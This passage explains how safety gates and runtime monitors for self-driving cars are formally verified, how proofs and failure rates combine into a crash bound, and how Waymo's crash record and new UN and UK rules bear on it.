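With a single threshold, control could switch between the neural network and the fallback many times a second. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* avoids this with two margins. With margins of 2 and 5 metres, for example, the fallback would take over at 85 metres and return control at 88.

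The paper proves that this arrangement is safe even if nothing is known about how the main controller works. The switch activates the fallback while the RSS condition is still true, and the fallback avoids a collision whenever it starts with that condition true, so the main controller cannot cause one.

The proof assumes that the vehicles behind keep their own safe distance, and that the switch acts the instant a condition fails. A real computer checks at intervals, so the time between checks has to count towards ρ. The switch also needs the true positions and speeds of the other vehicles.

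The paper then adds a second fallback for the earlier example of a car that must stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder. The first fallback tries to reach that place, but its proof assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or brakes, the second fallback takes over and only avoids collisions. The paper proves that the car avoids collisions in both cases, and that it also stops at the right place if the other vehicles keep a constant speed. In principle the controllers could hand control back and forth forever, so the paper also shows how to prevent this with a counter or a timer.

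In simulations with a prototype planner from Mazda as the main controller, the car never collided, and it reached the shoulder in every run when no other car braked. In one run, another car braked for half a second while the autonomous car was accelerating to merge. The second fallback braked, then returned control once the other car stopped braking, and the autonomous car completed the merge. When the other car braked for two seconds, the autonomous car merged behind a different vehicle instead of in front of it.

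### When parts of the gate fail

The proof for the simplex architecture assumes that the switch and the fallback keep working. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) examines what a car should do as its parts fail one after another. The design has a main channel that normally drives and a simpler safety channel with its own sensors. Each channel monitors the other, and the car changes mode when either detects a fault.

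| Mode | When it applies | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No fault | Drives normally |
| Detour | Fault in the safety channel | Drives to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort stop | Fault in the main channel, or conditions outside the operating domain | Pulls over gently, using the safety channel |
| Safe stop | The main channel's network or vehicle controller has also failed | Pulls over quickly or stops in its lane |
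| Emergency stop | Faults in both channels | Brakes as hard as it can without using its sensors |

Fu and colleagues described each component as a state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. A program then examined every possible sequence of events in the model. They required that the system never deadlock, that exactly one working component always control the car, and that the car change to the right mode after a fault.

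The check found a deadlock, a sequence of events that left the system stuck. The network between components could hold only a limited number of messages at a time. With room for one or two, an early version of the design met every requirement. With room for three, the program ran for more than ten days before it found the deadlock. Fault reports from the safety channel had filled the network just as the main channel's vehicle controller tried to send the command for detour mode. The controller could not send its command until there was room, and there was no room because it was not reading the reports.

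Fu and colleagues fixed the deadlock by letting the controller read reports while it waits. The final model, with more than a billion states, met all the requirements. Like other deadlocks between programs, this one could have happened on a verified kernel. The two smaller checks had passed despite the deadlock, so passing with three messages does not prove that the design meets the requirements with four.

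The model assumes that the car detects every fault, that its power supply never fails, and that it is safe as soon as it begins a safe stop or an emergency stop. The proof therefore covers the logic of handing over control, but not an undetected, gradual loss of lidar range or the danger from a lorry behind the car as it stops.

### Evidence for each command

A gate that relies on learned perception inherits its errors. If the network classifies a van as sky, the van is missing from the list of objects, and the switch will approve full speed because it calculates the gap to the next object on the list.

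Giving the gate its own perception software doesn't easily solve this. Jackson and colleagues argue that a gate should be simple enough to verify, should intervene only when there is real danger, and should prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They think a conventional gate can have only two of these properties. Suppose it stops the car when more than 10 per cent of lidar readings show something close. Snowflakes could then stop the car on an empty road, but raising the threshold could make the gate miss a motorcycle. Software that tells snow from motorcycles would do better but would be hard to verify.

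Their alternative uses the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. For every action, the main controller must submit a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings that show it is safe. Each sensor cryptographically signs its readings, so the controller can select readings but cannot invent them. A small checker either accepts the certificate or stops the car.

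To continue straight ahead, the controller submits a set of lidar points. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The checker confirms that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points cover the whole width and height of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. An obstacle larger than the gaps would have blocked at least one of these beams. The controller can leave out reflections from snow if the remaining points are dense enough. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out those reflections too, the points will have a gap there, and the checker will reject the certificate.

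Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the checker correctly let the car continue. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which represented branches, and the checker rejected the certificate.

The checker has 32 lines of code, while the controller has 2,162 even without machine learning. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checker's code performs the checks correctly. The version they verified differs slightly from the one on the car, although they say the two behave identically. They also proved that no obstacle longer than the largest gap between neighboring points on a line can fit between those points, and confirmed this with the automatic solver Z3 for up to 99 points.

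However, the paper's final guarantee is slightly too strong. The lidar points form horizontal rows, and each point may lie a little above or below its row's stated height. The paper adds this deviation to the row spacing once, but it should add it twice, because the points in one row may all be too low while those in the row above are all too high. If rows are 20 centimetres apart and points may deviate by 2, the paper rules out any wide obstacle taller than 22 centimetres, but one of 23 could fit between the rows. The error is easy to correct. The solver missed it because it checked only the result for a single line, which the researchers then extended to two dimensions by hand.

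The guarantee also has physical limits. In an earlier version also titled *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues calculated that one setting rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At that distance the certificate would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The model car's lidar had only 16 rows, so it could miss a parking barrier that fell between two of them. The checker considers only size, so it would stop the car for a large paper bag or a rock.

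The test car did not sign its lidar readings. In separate trials, a simple method took 1.4 milliseconds to sign and check 100 points, which is fast enough, while a standard public-key method took half a second. Such a signature shows which sensor produced a reading but not when, so a real system would also have to sign the time. Otherwise a faulty controller could submit readings from before the van appeared.

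### Checking lane lines

Chow and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane lines. The controller submits a signed camera image and the positions of the lines it found. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses simple image processing to check for bright markings or edges where the lines should be.

On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several lane-detection mistakes, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lane lines when cars waiting at a traffic light hid the paint, and once because the paint had faded.

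Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop. If the car had to wait for the result, the safe distance in the motorway example would grow by about 10 metres. Chow and colleagues expected that better code could make the check fast enough.

A false line can also pass both tests. Chow and colleagues suspect that a Tesla steered towards a concrete barrier because sunlight reflected along it looked like a lane marking. They therefore added lidar points to the certificate to show that the lines are on the ground. When they put one line of tape on a raised platform, the two lines still looked plausible in the camera image, but the checker rejected them.

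That version depends on unverified software to locate the ground, and it can fail on steep or uneven roads. Nobody in the project had proved the camera checks correct either. Chow and colleagues consider lane certificates inherently less trustworthy than lidar ones, because a lane is a social convention. No physical measurement can show that a white line means "keep left of here" in the way that a laser beam can show that a space is empty.

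### From a proved rule to machine code

A proof about driving treats numbers as exact and motion as continuous, but a car's computer rounds numbers and acts in steps. Strauss and Mitsch's translation of RSS into Python still treated the computer's arithmetic as exact. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain of tools that carries a safety proof down to machine code.

Their example is a slow robot in a corridor. Let d be its distance from the nearest obstacle, V its top speed and ε the longest time between two decisions. The rule lets the robot choose any speed up to V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise makes it stop. If V is 1 m/s and ε is 0.1 seconds, the robot may keep moving only if it has at least 10 centimetres of free space. The theorem prover KeYmaera X shows that a robot following this rule never hits the obstacle. In the model, the robot can stop instantly, which is a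 reasonable approximation for a slow robot but not for a car.

VeriPhy then generates two monitors from the proved model. The first checks commands from an untrusted controller, such as a neural network. If the obstacle is 8 centimetres away and the controller outputs a command of half a metre per second, the monitor replaces it with a stop. VeriPhy proves that the robot stays safe whatever the untrusted controller commands, as long as the physical assumptions hold.

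The second monitor checks those assumptions against the sensor readings. If the robot is moving at 1 m/s and made its last decision 0.04 seconds ago, it could travel another 6 centimetres before the next one, so it needs at least that much clear space ahead. If somebody has just put a box 3 centimetres in front of it, the monitor raises an alarm. By then the guarantee no longer holds, and VeriPhy hands control to unverified recovery code. A monitor for icy roads would have the same weakness, because it could detect that the tyres had lost their grip but couldn't restore it.

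To handle rounding, VeriPhy stores each quantity as a lower and an upper limit, both 32-bit whole numbers, and always rounds outwards. If the robot needs at least 10 centimetres and the calculated distance is between 9 and 11, the comparison gives "unknown". The robot then stops, because the monitor accepts a command only on a definite yes. The same rule would have caught the meaningless value that the brake limiter passed on. In principle the limits could also represent sensor error, but the proof assumes that each reading is exact.

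Finally, a verified compiler turns the program into machine code. The proof assumes that the drivers for the sensors and motors, the cores of two theorem provers, a solver for arithmetic and a small hand-written program that reads in the proofs all work correctly. It also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

A verified kernel such as seL4 could turn that last assumption into a theorem, although the unfinished proofs about system calls would leave a gap between the kernel and the monitor. The monitor must also finish within ε. VeriPhy makes the monitor's running time more predictable by clearing unused memory after every cycle, but this does not prove a worst-case execution time. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reports that a new logical foundation has since made the method more robust and extended it to more kinds of model.

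### How much a gate gets in the way

The commenter's objection depends partly on how often a gate would take over, how often it would do so needlessly, and how much slower the car would be. None of these designs comes with such figures from ordinary traffic, but some existing results show where the objection is strong.

In Haydon and colleagues' simulated intersection, at most about a tenth of a gate's interventions would have been unnecessary, which is fairly good. But they chose the cases to cover a range of positions and speeds, not to match how often each occurs on real roads.

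The objection is stronger on the motorway. A network trained on careful human driving might keep a two-second gap, which is 60 metres at 30 m/s. RSS with the earlier values requires 83 metres, so the gate would be braking almost all the time. A developer could retrain the network to keep a longer gap, or justify a higher value for the car's own braking. The higher value could shorten the required gap so much that the gate would seldom intervene. Much of the restriction comes from the assumed values, so better evidence about brakes and tyres would help more than a more sophisticated gate.

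False alarms are harder to fix. At ten checks a second, a gate that wrongly rejects one command in 100,000 would make the car brake for no reason about once every three hours. The gate could wait for three rejections in a row, but the extra 0.2 seconds would add about 11 metres to the safe distance at motorway speed. Waiting would prevent alarms caused by a brief glitch but not those caused by a faded lane line, which would fail every check for several seconds. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining evidence from successive images, so that a car could keep following a line that other vehicles occasionally hide.

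A gate can also be less strict about when it intervenes. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that lets a vehicle temporarily violate its long-term safety condition, as long as it stays safe in the short term and a fallback can restore that condition. If another driver cut in, such a monitor might let the car slow gently instead of braking hard. The vehicle stayed on the track and avoided obstacles in a realistic racing simulator.

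In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used VeriPhy on robots that follow a series of points under speed limits, and proved both safety and progress towards those points. A provable gate therefore need not stop a vehicle from doing its job, at least for a robot with a simple task. A proof of progress in city traffic would need assumptions about other drivers, because they can block a road indefinitely.

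### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these gates fall back on braking, which is not always safe. Self-driving cars from many manufacturers have braked hard for no obvious reason, and IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that this "phantom braking" can cause rear-end collisions. A gate with frequent false alarms would create the same risk. Because Manheim's bound would leave out most of these collisions, a gate could reduce at-fault crashes and still increase the total.

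Jackson and colleagues admit that their design could make this problem worse, because a bug in the controller can produce a bad certificate when the road is clear. They argue that a car whose software has failed should normally stop, but concede that this is less convincing if stopping is itself risky. They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after an arithmetic error made its guidance system shut down. The shutdown was the immediate cause of the loss, but nobody knows whether the rocket would have survived if the system had ignored the error.

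Sometimes the car has to move to be safe. Manheim hopes that an autonomous car would get out of the way if another car drove straight at it, even if it then hit a stationary object. A gate that can only brake would leave the autonomous car in the other car's path, and might block the network's attempt to swerve. To allow the swerve, engineers would have to prove a separate rule that covers what happens in the next lane.

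Manheim also treats tricks that make a car pull over unnecessarily as a nuisance, not a safety issue. That is reasonable on a quiet street, but on a busy motorway, someone who could trigger the gate at will could cause a serious crash.

### Replacing the network

Manheim suggests two alternatives to a gate. One is to train a much simpler model to imitate the network, verify that model, and let it drive. The simpler model could be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the gap and the two vehicles' speeds that ends in a choice of acceleration. If the tree had 10,000 endings, a program could check each one and confirm that the car always brakes when the gap is too short. But the proof applies only to the simpler model, which would probably handle unusual situations worse than the original network. Its inputs would still come from perception software.

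The other alternative, which Manheim calls constructible AI, is to build the driver from separate parts and prove properties of the combination. This works well for parts with a clear specification, such as the stages of the pull-over manoeuvre. A part that finds vans in camera images has no such specification, so the proof would have to assume that it works.

Engineers can also verify some properties of a neural network directly. In 2021 Jackson and colleagues found these methods promising but saw no evidence yet that they worked for industrial systems. The tools have become much faster since then. A typical proof shows that no small change in the brightness of an image's pixels can alter the network's answer. It covers every such change, which testing could not do, but only for the images that engineers have checked, so it does not cover a van seen from a new angle.

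Verification is more useful for a small network that only controls the car's movement, because its inputs are a few numbers and engineers can specify what it should do with them. Even for such a network, researchers may prefer a gate. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues modelled the task of reaching a point with the right heading and speed so they could reason formally about whether a controller does it correctly.

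By 2026, AI had made proofs much less laborious, as the verification of the xv6 kernel in 102 days shows. The missing specification is now a bigger obstacle than the labour, because nobody has a formal definition of which pixels show a van. Certified Control partly avoids this problem by specifying empty space instead of vans. That could also help with end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering and braking without producing a list of objects. Jackson and colleagues see such networks as a poor fit for their method, since the main controller has to justify its actions. But a separate program could select the lidar points, because the checker relies only on the signed readings, not on how they were chosen.

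## Combining proofs and failure rates into a crash bound

Manheim's post promises a bound but doesn't calculate one. Once the theorems exist, the calculation takes only a few lines.

### Adding up the assumptions

The theorems about the separate layers can be combined because each one's conclusion is an assumption of the next. If the processor works as its manual describes, the kernel keeps programs from interfering with each other. If the kernel does this and the sensor data are correct, the driving software follows the RSS rules. If the software follows the rules and the road has at least the assumed friction, the car causes no crash. The combined theorem therefore assumes only that the processor works as described, the sensor data are correct and the road has at least the assumed friction. Nobody has proved the second step for a real car's software, so the calculation gives the bound a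 car would have if somebody did.

Call the remaining conditions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. If they all hold throughout an hour, the car causes no crash in that hour. So if it does cause one, at least one condition was false. The chance of an at-fault crash is therefore no greater than the chance that at least one condition is false, which is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

P(at-fault crash in an hour) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + P(A₂ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails).

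This last step is the union bound, which doesn't require the failures to be independent. Suppose that in 1,000 hours of driving the sensors fail in three hours and the friction is too low in four, and that a snowstorm causes both problems in two of those hours. The sum is seven, but there were only five bad hours. Overlap can make the sum too high but never too low. Multiplying the failure rates of two sensor channels is riskier, because a common cause makes the product too low.

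The inequality does require the list of conditions to be complete, since a crash could otherwise happen while all the listed ones were true. A condition also has to count as failing if it is false at any time during the hour. If a lidar broke yesterday and nobody noticed, the condition about sensors still fails today.

The sum may be far higher than the true risk, because most failures do no harm. For example, a car can cross a patch of ice without having to brake. Engineers can tighten the bound by assuming only that the road has enough friction whenever the car has to brake hard. That assumption fails less often, but estimating its failure rate requires knowing how often ice and hard braking coincide. The sum remains a valid bound even if its terms are dependent on each other, but dependence between ice and hard braking can greatly change the value of this one term.

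### An illustrative bound

The following figures are invented to show how the arithmetic works. They are not measurements of any car.

| Condition | Chance of failing in an hour |
|---|---|
| The computer hardware works as the proofs assume | 10⁻⁸ |
| The sensors and perception software miss nothing that matters for safety | 10⁻⁶ |
| The road has the assumed friction when the car needs it | 10⁻⁵ |
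| Sum | 1.101 × 10⁻⁵ |

The car would cause at most one crash in about 91,000 hours on average. An owner who drove 500 hours a year could expect at most one in about 180 years.

Friction contributes 91 per cent of the total, so improvements elsewhere make little difference:

| Improvement | Bound per hour | Average time between at-fault crashes, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.101 × 10⁻⁵ | 90,800 hours |
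| Hardware that never fails | 1.100 × 10⁻⁵ | 90,900 hours |
| Perception that never fails | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,900 hours |
| Friction failures ten times rarer | 2.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 498,000 hours |

The kernel has no row because its proof replaces the kernel's failure rate with the failure rates of the proof's assumptions, which are mostly about hardware. If an unverified kernel crashed or corrupted the planner's memory once in 10,000 hours, it would add 10⁻⁴ to the sum and make the bound ten times worse. Once a proof has removed that term, improving the kernel further would barely lower the bound, so the money would be better spent on finding out how slippery roads are.

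A real list would be much longer. It would include late results from the graphics processor, worn brakes and errors in the car's map, and any of these could be the largest term.

### Hours, miles and single events

Engineers state hardware failure rates per hour, while road statistics usually give crashes per mile. Dividing an hourly rate by the average speed gives the rate per mile. At 30 mph, the illustrative bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, or one at-fault crash in 2.7 million miles. At 60 mph, the same hourly bound would give one in 5.4 million miles, but it would probably change with speed, because a faster car needs more friction and detects obstacles later.

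Some failures have a probability per event rather than per hour. Suppose a car has to brake hard once every 20 hours and the friction is too low in one of every 5,000 hard stops. The failure rate is then 1/20 × 1/5,000, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Engineers have to measure the 1-in-5,000 figure over hard stops, not over all driving.

For software, the event is usually a single input. At ten images a second, a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous errors per hour allows one such error in 36 billion images.

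Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that self-driving cars might aim for one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the American rate. They convert this to around 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph, but the exact figure is 3 × 10⁻⁸. They doubt that the public would accept this rate. They quote a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill about ten times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think a plausible target is 100 or even 1,000 times better than human driving, which would match or exceed the requirement for airliners.

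### Adding the crashes that others cause

To bound the chance of any crash, engineers have to add the chance of a crash that is not the car's fault. Such a crash can happen when another driver runs a red light, a van brakes harder than RSS assumes, or a child steps out too late for any car to stop. Engineers cannot derive this chance from proofs about the car, because it depends on how often other people make mistakes.

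Waymo's figures give a rough estimate of the rate of crashes the car does not cause. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its driverless cars, regardless of fault. At 30 mph that is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly twice the illustrative at-fault bound. Adding the two gives a limit of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour on all injury crashes. This limit is too high if Waymo's cars caused some of the reported crashes, because the sum counts those twice. It also applies only to a car that drives like Waymo's on similar streets.

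### Terms without a reliable number

The seL4 crash bug disclosed in July 2026 came from an assumption about cache maintenance that the kernel's developers had listed. Anyone calculating a crash bound before then would probably have put the chance of that assumption failing close to zero. An unlisted assumption is worse, because the bound has no term for it. For example, the original RSS definition lacked a braking condition, which could have left a car too close to a lorry even though every term in the bound was small.

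The argument may also be wrong. A theorem may not mean what its users think, or the same word may mean different things in two layers. Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a subjective probability, so engineers who are 95 per cent confident in their assurance accept a 5 per cent chance that the system contains faults. This 5 per cent is not an hourly crash rate, because a faulty car may still drive for years without crashing. Testing can show roughly how much this chance of faults matters.

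Suppose a faulty car would cause crashes at an unknown rate of q per hour. The chance that it gets through n hours of testing and then causes a crash in the next hour is about q × e^(−qn). This chance is low if q is very small, because the car seldom crashes, and also if q is large, because the car would almost certainly have crashed during the test. It is highest at q = 1/n, where it is about 0.37/n. If we multiply this by the 5 per cent chance that the car is faulty, and allow for the car having passed its test, the chance of a crash in the next hour is at most 0.02/n.

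After 10,000 hours without an at-fault crash, doubt about the argument therefore adds at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour to the crash bound, twice the illustrative term for the sensors. Reducing it to match the hardware term would take about two million such hours. The 95 per cent confidence in the argument is still a judgement, and engineers who were only 80 per cent confident would need about five times as much testing to reach the same bound.

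Bloomfield and Rushby use a method of this kind, conservative Bayesian inference, to explain why airliners are safe although nobody could test them for long enough. Without other information, n failure-free hours give only an even chance of another n. With 95 per cent confidence that there are no faults, another 10n hours without failure become likely. So 10,000 hours of testing could support a small fleet that drives 100,000 hours in its first year. That year's experience then supports a larger fleet in the next, though early passengers still take a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman objects to this approach when it rests on testing alone, but accepts it when there is good reason for confidence beforehand.

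The method works only if the future resembles the past, and any software update could break that assumption. Engineers have to check the proofs again for the new version and reset n to zero unless they can show that the change does not affect the earlier evidence. Repeating the proofs could take little effort as AI takes over the work, but repeating a million hours of driving will still take a lot.

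We can't assign a stable rate to deliberate attacks either. The inequality still holds if one condition is that nobody attacks the car, but we can't tell from records of past driving how often that condition will fail next year. Manheim excludes attacks from the guarantee, but a buyer who wants to know the chance of being hurt would have to include them.

Attacks and bad updates can also affect many cars at once, which a bound for a single car does not show. If 10,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, the illustrative bound allows about one at-fault crash a day across the fleet. The same average would also allow three years without a crash followed by about 1,000 in one afternoon, a difference that would matter very much to a regulator.

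### Keeping the numbers true after deployment

Nancy Leveson argues that organisations have to maintain safety after deployment, and this applies to every measured term in the bound. According to Dietterich, Leveson documents how complex systems tend to drift towards greater risk, and the biggest threat is often budget cuts, layoffs and turnover among the people who look after them.

The sensor term shows how this could happen without any change to the code. In the earlier example of two independent channels that can fail unnoticed, checks every 100 hours kept double failures to about 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the company cuts its workshop staff and checks only every 1,000 hours, each channel has nearly a 10 per cent chance of failing between checks. Double failures become about ten times as frequent, which raises the sensor term from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁵, as large as the friction term.

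Leveson also studies accidents in which no component fails. Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures, and their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the loss of Ariane 5. System failures often happen because engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly and left out the people and organisations around it. Engineers can use Leveson's hazard analysis method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, to look for such unsafe interactions before they happen. In a crash bound, such an interaction would usually appear as a missing condition or a specification that permits something harmful.

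Manheim agreed that these issues are critical and deserve more attention, but thought it "counterproductive to try to embed difficult problems inside of addressable ones". On this view, engineers should be able to finish a proof about driving rules without first solving the problem of companies neglecting maintenance.

Manheim is right about the proofs, because a theorem about the kernel still holds when a workshop loses staff. The crash bound depends more on the organisation, because its largest terms are measurements of tyres, sensors and roads that somebody has to keep up to date.

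Monitoring can also reduce the risk, even if the first estimate was wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run. This holds under plausible assumptions even if the fleet keeps operating after someone discovers a fault, and even if some repairs are imperfect. Useful evidence includes near misses, such as Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes.

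### How much driving can show

A manufacturer could skip the proofs and drive its cars until their record is convincing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far the cars would have to go. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, a figure that also follows from the 3/p rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

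One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer cars would take longer to test because deaths would be rarer.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish software failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 114 years before the first failure could be expected.

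They also considered whether engineers could find bugs, fix them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running several versions of the software doesn't avoid the problem, because testing whether the versions fail independently is as hard as testing whether two sensor channels do.

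Large fleets have made much more testing practical. Butler and Finelli thought that costs would rarely allow more than ten copies of a system to be tested at once, but Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week. The fleet's 271 million driverless miles would take about nine million hours at 30 mph. If a given kind of failure had never occurred in that time, Waymo could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was below 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That would be enough to check the illustrative friction and sensor terms, but not the hardware term, which is more than 30 times smaller than this bound. The fleet also collected this evidence while carrying passengers and running many versions of the software.

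Driving can refute a low crash bound much faster than it can confirm one. If a manufacturer claims at most one at-fault crash in 100 million hours, the chance of a crash in the first million hours should be at most 1 per cent. A crash that early would be strong evidence that some assumption is false or missing. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, because the proof stays the same when the world differs from the model.

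### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
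| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

This means the vehicles had about 180 injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The reduction ranged from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco.

The method looks sound in its main points, although Waymo did the analysis itself. The company counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The crash figures for human drivers come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. The methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

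Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes between human drivers that police never hear about. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and still shows an 82 per cent reduction, so the adjustment cannot explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

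An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'. The study covers an earlier period and a broader class of crashes than Waymo's injury figures, so the two results don't contradict each other.

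The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most about three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. It marks cases as unknown if it could not get the police report in time. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure requires no deaths and uses a human death rate that covers all kinds of roads and vehicles. Waymo's mileage does not prove that its cars kill fewer people, although the fall in serious injuries makes that likely.

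Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, and replaced each driver involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulation matches real traffic, but they suggest that a careful car can also prevent many crashes that would not have been its fault.

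The breakdown by crash type supports the same conclusion. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up nearly half of its total. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind, so Manheim's bound may leave out many of these crashes.

The figures describe past driving on city streets without appreciable snow, and they pool all software versions. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' reliance on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures therefore do not show how a new version would behave on an icy motorway. A proof could cover that case before the first drive, if its assumptions about ice were true. The driving record, however, includes the effects of causes that nobody thought to model.

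### What UN and UK rules require

Regulators have not asked for a proved bound. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) explains that the central requirement is for a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

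Manufacturers have to show this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers also need an audited safety management system for the product's whole life, and have to monitor and report how the cars perform after deployment. The rules rely more on these measures than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report accompanying the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. On maintenance, the rules are closer to Leveson than to Manheim, because they make the organisation part of what an authority approves.

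The rules take two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States put into effect through their own procedures, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object, so the UN Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

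No fixed number defines a "competent and careful" driver. Under a proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define such a driver, and the guidance would not presume that any single method is better. The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, is a little more specific. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

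Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims for the safety principles that ministers must write. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The principles are still in draft; a consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports.

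These standards differ from both kinds of evidence. Waymo's figures for human drivers are averages that include people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so beating them by 82 per cent does not by itself show that a car drives as well as a careful and competent driver. Waymo says that a crash rate for unimpaired drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

A proved bound on at-fault crashes would also miss part of the British standard because it leaves out crashes that other people cause. The draft principles include anticipating hazards, and careful drivers often prevent crashes that would have been someone else's fault. The second aim concerns road safety as a whole, so crashes count regardless of who causes them. A manufacturer could include Manheim's bound in its safety case, but would still need driving data to show how its cars cope with other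 people's mistakes.
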